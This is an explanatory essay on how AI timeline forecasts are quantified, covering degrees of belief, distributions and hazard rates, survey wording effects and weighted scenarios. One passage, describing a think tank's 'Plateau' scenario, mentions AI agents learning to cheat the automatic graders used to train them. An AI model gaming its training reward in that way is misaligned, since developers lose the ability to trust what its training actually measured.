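# Putting numbers on arguments about AI progress: probabilities, timelines and why people disagree about them

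## What a numerical AI timeline says

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches a stated level of capability or impact, which forecasters call the milestone. AI companies, academics, forecasting platforms and small research groups publish timelines, and their dates differ widely. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, sees an even chance that remote work will be fully automated by 2045. Both forecasts appear in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

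Most everyday arguments about AI progress don't include a probability distribution. Someone might say, "Current methods will probably get there, unless they stall." Two people can agree with that sentence and still expect different decades, because it doesn't specify the event, its probability, its date or the conditions it depends on. "There" could mean AI that does every remote job or AI that has doubled the world's rate of technological progress, and the two may arrive years apart. "Probably" covers everything from just over 50% to near certainty. Without a date, no number of disappointing years could count against the claim. The claim also depends on whether current methods stall, and the speaker hasn't said how likely that is.

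A speaker could say more exactly that there is a 70% chance that current methods keep improving until 2035, and that if they do, there is an 80% chance that AI able to do every remote job exists by the end of that year. Forecasters use the term "operationalisation" for rewriting a vague claim as a question whose answer people can later check.

### Probability as a degree of belief

Forecasters treat the 80% as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a particular person is. It can't be a frequency, because nobody can count how often such AI arrived by 2035 in a hundred similar worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the classic way to measure a degree of belief, which uses bets. The bet is a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A person who would buy or sell that ticket at 80p has a degree of belief of 80%.

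Real bets are an awkward way to measure what people believe. People may refuse to bet, or bet in a way that hides what they think, and the prize may be worthless by the time it is due. Around the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. Bets on AI have a milder version of this problem, since AI might upend the economy. One way around these difficulties is to ask only what price a person considers fair for a bet, whether or not any money changes hands.

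Two people can hold different degrees of belief on the same evidence without either making an arithmetic mistake, but each person's own probabilities must be consistent. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 28% chance of first arriving in one presidential term, a 35% chance in the next, and a 55% chance in one or the other. A bettor could sell this person a £1 ticket on each term, for 28p and 35p, and buy from them a £1 ticket on "either term" for 55p. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the bettor keeps 8p. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The person can avoid it by raising the 55% to 63%, the sum of the other two probabilities.

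Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something will happen to the chance that it won't. A probability of 80% means odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1 in favour.

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

In the rewritten claim, 80% is the chance that AI reaches the milestone if current methods keep improving. The chance that the methods keep improving and AI reaches the milestone is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, or 56%. The speaker's full forecast should be higher, because AI might also reach it by some other method after a stall.

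Published forecasts often include a condition of this kind in parentheses. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A reader who thinks governments or companies will deliberately slow AI down could accept that forecast and still expect a later date.

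### Describing a whole distribution

A milestone could arrive in any of many years, so a timeline needs a probability for each of them. The vocabulary is easiest to see in an invented case with only a few years in it. Suppose an engineer gives these chances for the opening of a delayed railway line:

| Year | Chance of opening in that year | Cumulative probability by year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
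| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| 2029 | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| 2030 | 15% | 75% | 38% |
| Later or never | 25% | – | – |

The cumulative probability is the chance that the line has opened by the end of a given year. The mode is the single most likely opening year, here 2028. The median is the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, here 2029. The mode and median can differ, so the engineer can think the line will probably still be closed at the end of 2028, even though that is the most likely year for it to open.

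An 80% interval runs from the date when the cumulative probability reaches 10% to the date when it reaches 90%. The engineer's interval starts at the end of 2027 and ends sometime after 2030.

The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With F(t) for the cumulative probability by the end of year t, it is

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)]

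The engineer gives a 60% chance that the line will still be closed at the start of 2029 and a 20% chance that it will open that year, so the hazard rate for 2029 is 20/60, or one third. In 2030 the chance of an opening is lower than in 2029, but the hazard rate is higher because the line is less likely to still be closed when the year starts. The idea comes from the study of lifetimes. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, an open textbook chapter whose examples include light bulbs and aircraft landing gear, presents the hazard function as one of four ways to represent the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore start with yearly hazard rates and calculate the probability of each date, or do the reverse.

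### One distribution, several dates

Daniel Kokotajlo publishes his timeline distributions in unusual detail. He worked on OpenAI's policy team and later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Ord examines Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The mode was 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then, the median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier.

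Kokotajlo could have given 2028 as the most likely year, even though his own numbers put the odds at nearly 3 to 1 against the milestone arriving by then. He could also have given 2030, the year by which it had an even chance of arriving. If asked how long the wait might reasonably be, he could have said "perhaps 25 years", and that still left a 10% chance of a longer wait. If three journalists each reported one of these answers, readers could mistake a single forecast for a disagreement between three people.

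Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term (ending in January 2029), 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The cumulative probabilities by the end of each term are 28%, 63% and 76%. If the milestone has not arrived by January 2029, the chance that it arrives in the next term is 35/72, or 49%. If it has not arrived by the end of that term either, the chance for the following one is 13/37, or 35%.

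The same figures show why a forecaster's date can move later without a change of mind. If the milestone has not arrived by January 2029 and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else relevant, 72% of his original probability remains. His new median is the date by which half of that, 36%, is used up. He gave 35% to the next term, from January 2029 to January 2033, so the new median falls just after January 2033, about two years later than the old one.

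The distribution is skewed, with a long tail of later dates. This is partly because, as of early 2026, the median was only about five years away, so the milestone could come at most about five years before it but decades after it. The AI Futures Project gave another reason in reply to a reader. It expects the computing power and human workforce behind AI research to grow more slowly over time, which spreads the later arrival dates over more years.

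Some news reports have already misled readers by confusing the mode with the median. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several newspapers had compared its old modal year with its new medians and reported the gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030, but by less than that comparison suggested. The forecasters can also be imprecise about the distinction. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario had tried to show what the team thought most likely, and that for timelines one "could debate" whether this meant the median or the mode.

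Ord suspects that much of the argument over timelines comes from this. People who are worried or excited about AI say the world could be transformed within a few years, while more conservative people say 10 to 20 years is more likely than a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own probability distribution. He adds that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most of the public hears a deadline. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says two of the most common mistakes are quoting a single year without error bars and using the same words for different events.

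Some disagreements remain even when forecasters give their full distributions. Ord overlaid three forecasts from 2023, by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, and found the same shape stretched by different amounts, with a good deal of overlap despite very different medians. Ord's own median is 2038, and he puts about a 20% chance on the next five years. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution put slightly more than 50% on the same period. Their milestones differ somewhat, since Ord is forecasting AI powerful enough to take over the world and to double the pace of science, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

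### Winters, breakthroughs and paradigms

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and most AI research at British universities lost its public funding. While a winter lasts, it lowers the hazard rate for an AI milestone, which moves probability into later years without making the milestone impossible.

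A breakthrough is a new idea or result that overcomes an obstacle existing methods could not. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, which lets it learn efficiently from huge amounts of text. Today's large language models are based on it. Ord points out that neither transformers nor large language models existed nine years before his essay, which gives some idea of how much could change in another nine.

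A paradigm is the basic approach to building AI. For much of the twentieth century, researchers mainly wrote rules and facts into their programs by hand. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in an image-recognition contest, and within a few years most of the field had turned to networks that learn from data. The present paradigm is large neural networks trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to a reward. A breakthrough can replace the paradigm or, like the transformer, work within it.

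People still disagree about whether the present paradigm is enough. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo wrote that he was unimpressed by claims about its limits, because AI had overcome one supposed limit after another in the previous ten years. He took two more seriously: current systems may not keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people do. But he doubted that AI had to overcome either one before it could greatly speed up AI research, and he expected new paradigms soon after that speedup. Ord thinks further conceptual breakthroughs may be necessary, and he told Wiblin that AI has not yet shown it can produce ideas that significant. If Kokotajlo is right, "current methods" and "a new paradigm" are more like stages of one future than alternatives, which makes it harder to give each its own probability.

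### From argument to number

Forecasters turn arguments like these into probabilities in four main ways. The simplest is to combine many people's judgements through a survey, forecasting platform or prediction market. Another is to weight scenarios. The forecaster lists futures, such as continued progress or a winter, that don't overlap and together cover every case, then multiplies the probability of each by the chance of reaching the milestone within it and adds up the results. When a claim holds only if several things are all true, forecasters can multiply the probabilities of the steps, as in the 0.7 × 0.8 calculation above. They can also extrapolate a trend in something measurable, such as computing power, company revenue or the length of task that AI can complete, to the level thought to mark the milestone.

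In practice, people combine these methods, and all of them require judgement. Lifland's version of the AI Futures Project model, which is based on an extrapolated trend, gave a median of late 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. He then moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

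## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Whatever method a forecaster uses, the question has to be put into words, and people can take the same words to mean different probabilities or different events. Researchers have measured how much their answers differ.

### What "likely" means

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the CIA office behind the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official told him he had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20, so they had approved the same wording while disagreeing about whether an attack was likely.

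Kent later proposed a fixed scale, on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12 points. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a similar one, with "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. But when the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports in 2009, the volunteers on average put "very likely" well below 90%, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers next to the words brought estimates closer to the panel's definitions.

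Readers also adjust the number to the event. Experiments in the 1980s showed that people take "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event is common anyway, so a likely snowfall in December sounds more probable than a likely snowfall in October. If the same happens with AI, someone who already expects rapid progress will hear a higher number in "AGI is likely by 2030" than a sceptic does, and both may think the speaker agrees with them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.)

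### Turning a company's prediction into a checkable claim

Anthropic's best-known forecast exists in several wordings. In March 2025 the company sent policy recommendations to the White House's science office. Its blog post about them said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" and cited an essay by Amodei as the source. But Amodei had written only that such AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. The recommendations said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

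In late 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research put rough numbers on these phrases in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The group took "we expect" to mean more than 50%, "could" to mean perhaps 25%, and the sentence about the administration to mean perhaps 80% by January 2029. For the sake of argument, it used about 50% by early 2027.

Amodei describes powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer as a remote worker would, and able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He says millions of copies could run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. It isn't clear how to check whether a system fits this description, so Redwood Research asked what such a system could automate. It concluded that powerful AI could do virtually all AI research and development, nearly all the remote research work of any one company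 in most scientific fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The date was vague too. Redwood Research took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, then extended that to the first half to be generous. Under its final version, Anthropic's prediction has failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of those three things. Redwood Research expected AI research to be the easiest to judge, because AI companies will try to automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will know whether they have succeeded.

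Redwood Research gave the prediction in this form about a 6% chance. It also thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years, so the 6% alone gives a misleading idea of its views.

A claim can include a number and a date and still be hard to check. In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction leaves open whose code counts and whether a throwaway script counts as much as a line in a finished product. Redwood Research's main objection was that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how useful AI is. It noted that AI was probably already writing most of the finished code at Anthropic, while some employees there reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster.

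Redwood Research also worked out what interim progress to expect if Anthropic was right. By June 2026, for example, AI would have to be making research engineers almost three times as productive. Redwood Research expected them to be only about 1.75 times as productive by the end of the year. It committed in advance to raising its probability from 6% to about 15% if progress by June matched the faster path.

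Redwood Research's 6% forecast is now a year old, and AI progress has been fast since then. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate. But much of the apparent conflict between the 6% and their forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 comes from the wording. Redwood Research's forecast is for powerful AI, which it considers more capable than a Superhuman AI Researcher, and its deadline is July 2027, while Lifland and colleagues allow the whole year.

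### Asking researchers the same thing in different ways

A survey can measure the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts did this with AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods, the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues and paid the roughly 15% who took part.

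The team asked for answers in two formats. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were asked for the chance of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the last period was 40 years. Each person kept the same format throughout.

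It also described the end point of automation in two ways. Some respondents forecast "High-Level Machine Intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "Full Automation of Labor", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions covered what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

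Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers. The medians were:

| Milestone | Asked for dates | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

On the "every task" question, people asked to name a date gave a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years. People asked to name a probability gave only a 30% chance for the same 20 years, and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. People were assigned to the formats at random, so the format is the only likely explanation for the difference. The gap was wider when both the format and the milestone changed. One group's median answer was a 50% chance within 20 years, and another's was a 10% chance within 50 years.

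Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in their earlier surveys. They don't know which format gives more accurate answers, so they weight both equally. One possible cause of the pattern is that someone who thinks a milestone is far-fetched can easily write "0%" when asked for a probability, whereas asking for the year when the chance reaches 10% implies that it eventually will.

Combining the question formats, Grace and colleagues put a 50% chance on machines beating people at every task by 2047 and being able to do every occupation by 2116. The gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys up to 2023.

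Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the occupation question first had to say when AI would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind that the phrase "every task" did not. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations. Some may have forecast when employers would really replace people, despite the instructions.

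The answers about single tasks are also somewhat inconsistent. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, three years later than their date for AI that outperforms people at every task, although different subsets of respondents answered the two questions. Over 1,000 researchers took the next survey, in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for solving such a problem was about 2054, but AI solved one in September 2026.

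The surveys are better at showing how opinion changes, because the wording has stayed almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Even the 2023 respondents who answered in the more conservative format put the date for every task fewer years away than the combined 2022 sample had.

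Careful wording can still get lost when others report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts full automation of labour with machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is a much easier standard to meet than beating people at every task. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and Grace and colleagues never asked about it.

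### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of cumulative probability to each person's points, then averaged the curves to get "50% by 2047".

For the curves they used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The probability of arrival around time t is proportional to

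t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

A computer searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and fitted probabilities at the respondent's three points. Suppose someone gives the median answers for every task, which are 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

Gamma curves fit other answers badly. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two points but not always three, and Adamczewski found that the method sometimes matched only two of the three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined result, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

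The choice between the mean and the median matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of reaching a milestone by some year at 0%, 0%, 2%, 30% and 95%. The mean is about 25% and the median is 2%. Answers about occupations followed roughly this pattern for 2040 and 2060, with most near zero and a few very high. For 2080 and 2100 they split into two clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Grace and colleagues used the mean, and Adamczewski preferred the median.

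Averaging the dates doesn't work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers, which made the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation about 784,000 years. Taking the geometric mean of everyone's odds, which gives more weight to extreme views, also fails. Many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and one such answer can make the whole average 0% or 100%.

Adamczewski's other big change was to pool the two milestones, on the grounds that "every task" and "every occupation" are two wordings of one question. His comparison looks like this:

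| Analysis | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His figure of 2110 for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Pooling the milestones accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073, since his method gives much the same 50% dates as the original when he keeps them apart. Using the median mainly affects the ends of the curve, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying forecasts are. Under the original method, a minority who think full automation will take many centuries keep the average so low that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

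Whether to pool the milestones is debatable. The 2073 date is an answer to a question that no respondent saw, and it hides the most striking result in the data. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the two answer formats, which also give different results, and that readers will remember only one date whatever the researchers do. He looked at seven articles that cited the survey and gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. He has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement and very low confidence in the median.

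He would rather people dropped the single date and said that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Even that summary leaves out how much the experts disagree. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

### Forecasting a vote

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). In 2025 the institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some homes have robots that can make coffee. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer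 and develops new cures for cancer. The "moderate" scenario is between these two.

The institute planned to let the panel decide whether progress had been "rapid", because no instrument measures that. It asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The institute can check the answers to that question and reward accurate forecasters. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario and 28% would choose the slow one.

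The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, one panelist might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer "23%", although the first is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote and the second gives it a 23% chance of winning.

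One of the report's authors defended treating the figures as the probability that a scenario best matches reality, arguing that the method relies on the panel's collective judgement being right. This interpretation is valid only if nearly all the panelists agree in 2030. By December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

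Critics also complained that the slow scenario wasn't very slow, and that the question had no option for even less progress. The same author replied that the wording "best match" covers anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. These people and the critics disagreed partly about what AI could do in 2025, and a question about 2030 can't separate that from their expectations about the future.

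The panel's 2026 question about AGI also depends on a vote, but it asks for a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens. The definition requires a commercially available system that can do two things:

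- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- do so at a running cost of no more than five times that of equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

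The words "assuming that it does" are easy to drop, and they change the date. A 50% chance by 2050 in the worlds where AGI arrives this century, multiplied by an 80% chance of being in such a world, comes to 40%. By 2065 the figure is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. An expert with these views therefore wouldn't reach even odds until the late 2050s. (The calculation is rough, because the figures are medians of different answers.)

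The definition is also easy to misstate. A footnote to the institute's own summary describes AGI as AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person at a task is considerably harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so a reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel was forecasting a more demanding milestone than it was.

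The same survey asked panelists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with past technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI will matter about as much as agriculture and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans, or 35% for one or the other. Yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. These answers may be consistent, since AI could transform society without meeting every condition in the definition of AGI. But a journalist could use the same survey to report either that experts see a one-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, or that they expect AGI around 2050.

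### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The biggest known effect of a response format comes from a question about human extinction. In a 2023 study for the Forecasting Research Institute, Ezra Karger and his colleagues asked people to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

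The two versions differed in both format and examples, so it's hard to tell which mattered more. People may find it difficult to express tiny probabilities as percentages. The examples may also have lowered their answers, since 1 in 20 looks huge next to 1 in 300,000.

In the surveys of AI researchers, the median chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI is also about 5%, and Grace doubts that those respondents really believe the chance is tiny. She argues that someone who believes it is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, whereas many respondents wrote 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. She also points out that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. Her arguments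 make it unlikely that the true median is one in many millions, but AI Impacts hasn't tested the "1 in X" format on AI researchers.

Her surveys have a smaller puzzle of the same kind. One group gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10% that this will happen because people can't control advanced AI. The second answer should have been lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

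### How much of the disagreement is wording

In the 2023 survey, the median wait for a 50% chance on the "every task" question was 20 years when people were asked for dates and 40 years when they were asked for probabilities. When the question asked for dates but was about occupations instead of tasks, the median was 70 years.

People who answered the same question differed by more than that. Among those who said when AI would master every task, the respondent at the 15th percentile expected a 50% chance of it within 7 years and the one at the 85th percentile within 50, about seven times as long. For all occupations together, the figures were 20 and 200 years. Background made less difference, with researchers who took their first degree in Asia expecting AI to master every task 11 years earlier than the others.

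Wording could therefore account for most or all of the gap between two published dates when the milestones or formats differ, but not for most of the disagreement within a group that has read the same question. Some of that disagreement may still come from people interpreting the words differently, as when they couldn't agree whether LEAP's slow scenario had already happened. But forecasters also disagree about milestones that leave little room for interpretation. In a 2025 LEAP survey, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

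Differences in wording can also hide disagreement. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and requires only performance at the 90th percentile, so it should be easier to meet than the AI researchers' milestone of "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Yet the researchers' forecast in 2023 was 2047, and the LEAP experts' forecast in 2026 was 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. If both groups had forecast the same milestone, LEAP's experts would probably have given a much later date than the researchers.

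## Weighting scenarios: current methods, a breakthrough, a new paradigm, a winter

Two people can read a question in exactly the same way and still disagree because they picture different futures. Weighting scenarios turns those pictures into a forecast, which is a weighted average:

P(by year t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + w₃ × P₃(t) + …

Each w is a scenario's weight, the probability that the scenario is true. Each P(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by year t if that scenario is true. The scenarios mustn't overlap, and their weights must add up to 100%. Repeating the sum for every year gives a full timeline, which statisticians call a mixture.

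### Two forecasters who would say the same thing

Suppose A and B are both forecasting AI that can do every remote job. Both say: "Current methods may be enough, but AI may need a breakthrough. It might even need a new paradigm. A winter is unlikely." Their numbers for the end of 2030 are:

| Scenario | A's weight | A's chance by 2030 | Adds to A's total | B's weight | B's chance by 2030 | Adds to B's total |
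|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 80% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| AI needs a breakthrough | 30% | 30% | 9% | 35% | 15% | 5.25% |
| AI needs a new paradigm | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 25% | 3% | 0.75% |
| Winter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 50.5% | 100% | | 18.5% |

A thinks the milestone is slightly more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2030, while B gives it less than a 20% chance.

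A and B disagree about how likely each scenario is and about how fast AI would progress within it. Swapping one set of numbers at a time shows how much each disagreement matters. If B adopts A's scenario weights but keeps B's own chances within each scenario, B's total rises from 18.5% to about 30%, which closes about 11.5 of the 32 points between them. If B instead adopts A's chances and keeps B's own weights, the total rises to 33%, which closes 14.5 points. The other 6 points close only if B adopts both. If those 6 are split equally between weights and chances, the weights explain about 45% of the gap.

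A and B could therefore settle every argument about which scenario is most likely and still be 20 points apart. They would do better to concentrate on the first row, which accounts for 27.5 of the 32 points. They could discuss what it would mean for current methods to be enough, and why B thinks that, even if they are, there's an even chance they will take until after 2030.

### Why a winter belongs on a different branch

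The four scenarios overlap, so their weights don't have a clear meaning. A winter is a loss of funding, whereas the other three scenarios are about what AI needs. Investors could lose interest even if current methods would have been enough, or because AI turned out to need a new paradigm.

A tree solves this by asking the two questions separately. B might divide the 15% for a winter like this:

| What AI needs | No winter by 2030 | Winter by 2030 | Total |
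|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond current methods | 25% | 2% | 27% |
| A breakthrough | 35% | 6% | 41% |
| A new paradigm | 25% | 7% | 32% |
| Total | 85% | 15% | 100% |

On these numbers, the chance of a winter is 7% (2/27) if current methods are enough but 22% (7/32) if AI needs a new paradigm, because disappointing products would drive investors away.

The tree barely changes B's forecast for 2030. B might now give the milestone a 20% chance of arriving despite a winter if current methods are enough, perhaps because companies finish the work in data centres they have already built. That raises the forecast only from 18.5% to 18.9%. The tree matters more for later dates, because how soon AI reaches the milestone after a winter depends on what it was missing, which the original list doesn't record.

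B can also use the tree to update on news. If funding collapses in 2028, the chance that current methods are enough falls from 27% to 13%, and the chance that AI needs a new paradigm rises from 32% to 47%.

Published scenario lists often combine questions in the same way. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios. In "Plateau", AI companies run out of good training data, their AI agents learn to cheat the automatic graders used to train them, and private investors stop funding huge new data centres. The leading company then bets on one last enormous training run. In one ending the run disappoints and a mild winter follows, and in the other it succeeds and the boom resumes. The centre chose its scenarios to be plausible and thought-provoking, and doesn't give them probabilities. Anyone weighting "Plateau" would have to estimate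 the chance of a technical ceiling and then the chance that investors stop funding data centres as well.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sorts experts into three camps and gives dates for each, but no weights. "Scaling maximalists" expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s from larger versions of current systems and AI's help with research. "Paradigm shift advocates" think deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) is a sound foundation but not enough. Some expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and others in the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" expect AI to transform the economy in the 2040s or later, because they think businesses and governments will be slow to adopt it. This last view is compatible with either of the others, as the review points out, so someone who expects AGI in 2029 could also expect most offices to look much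 the same in 2039.

The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios have numbers, but these are predicted shares of a vote, so they can't be used as weights in the formula.

### Cotra's weights

The best-known forecast made by weighting scenarios comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it.

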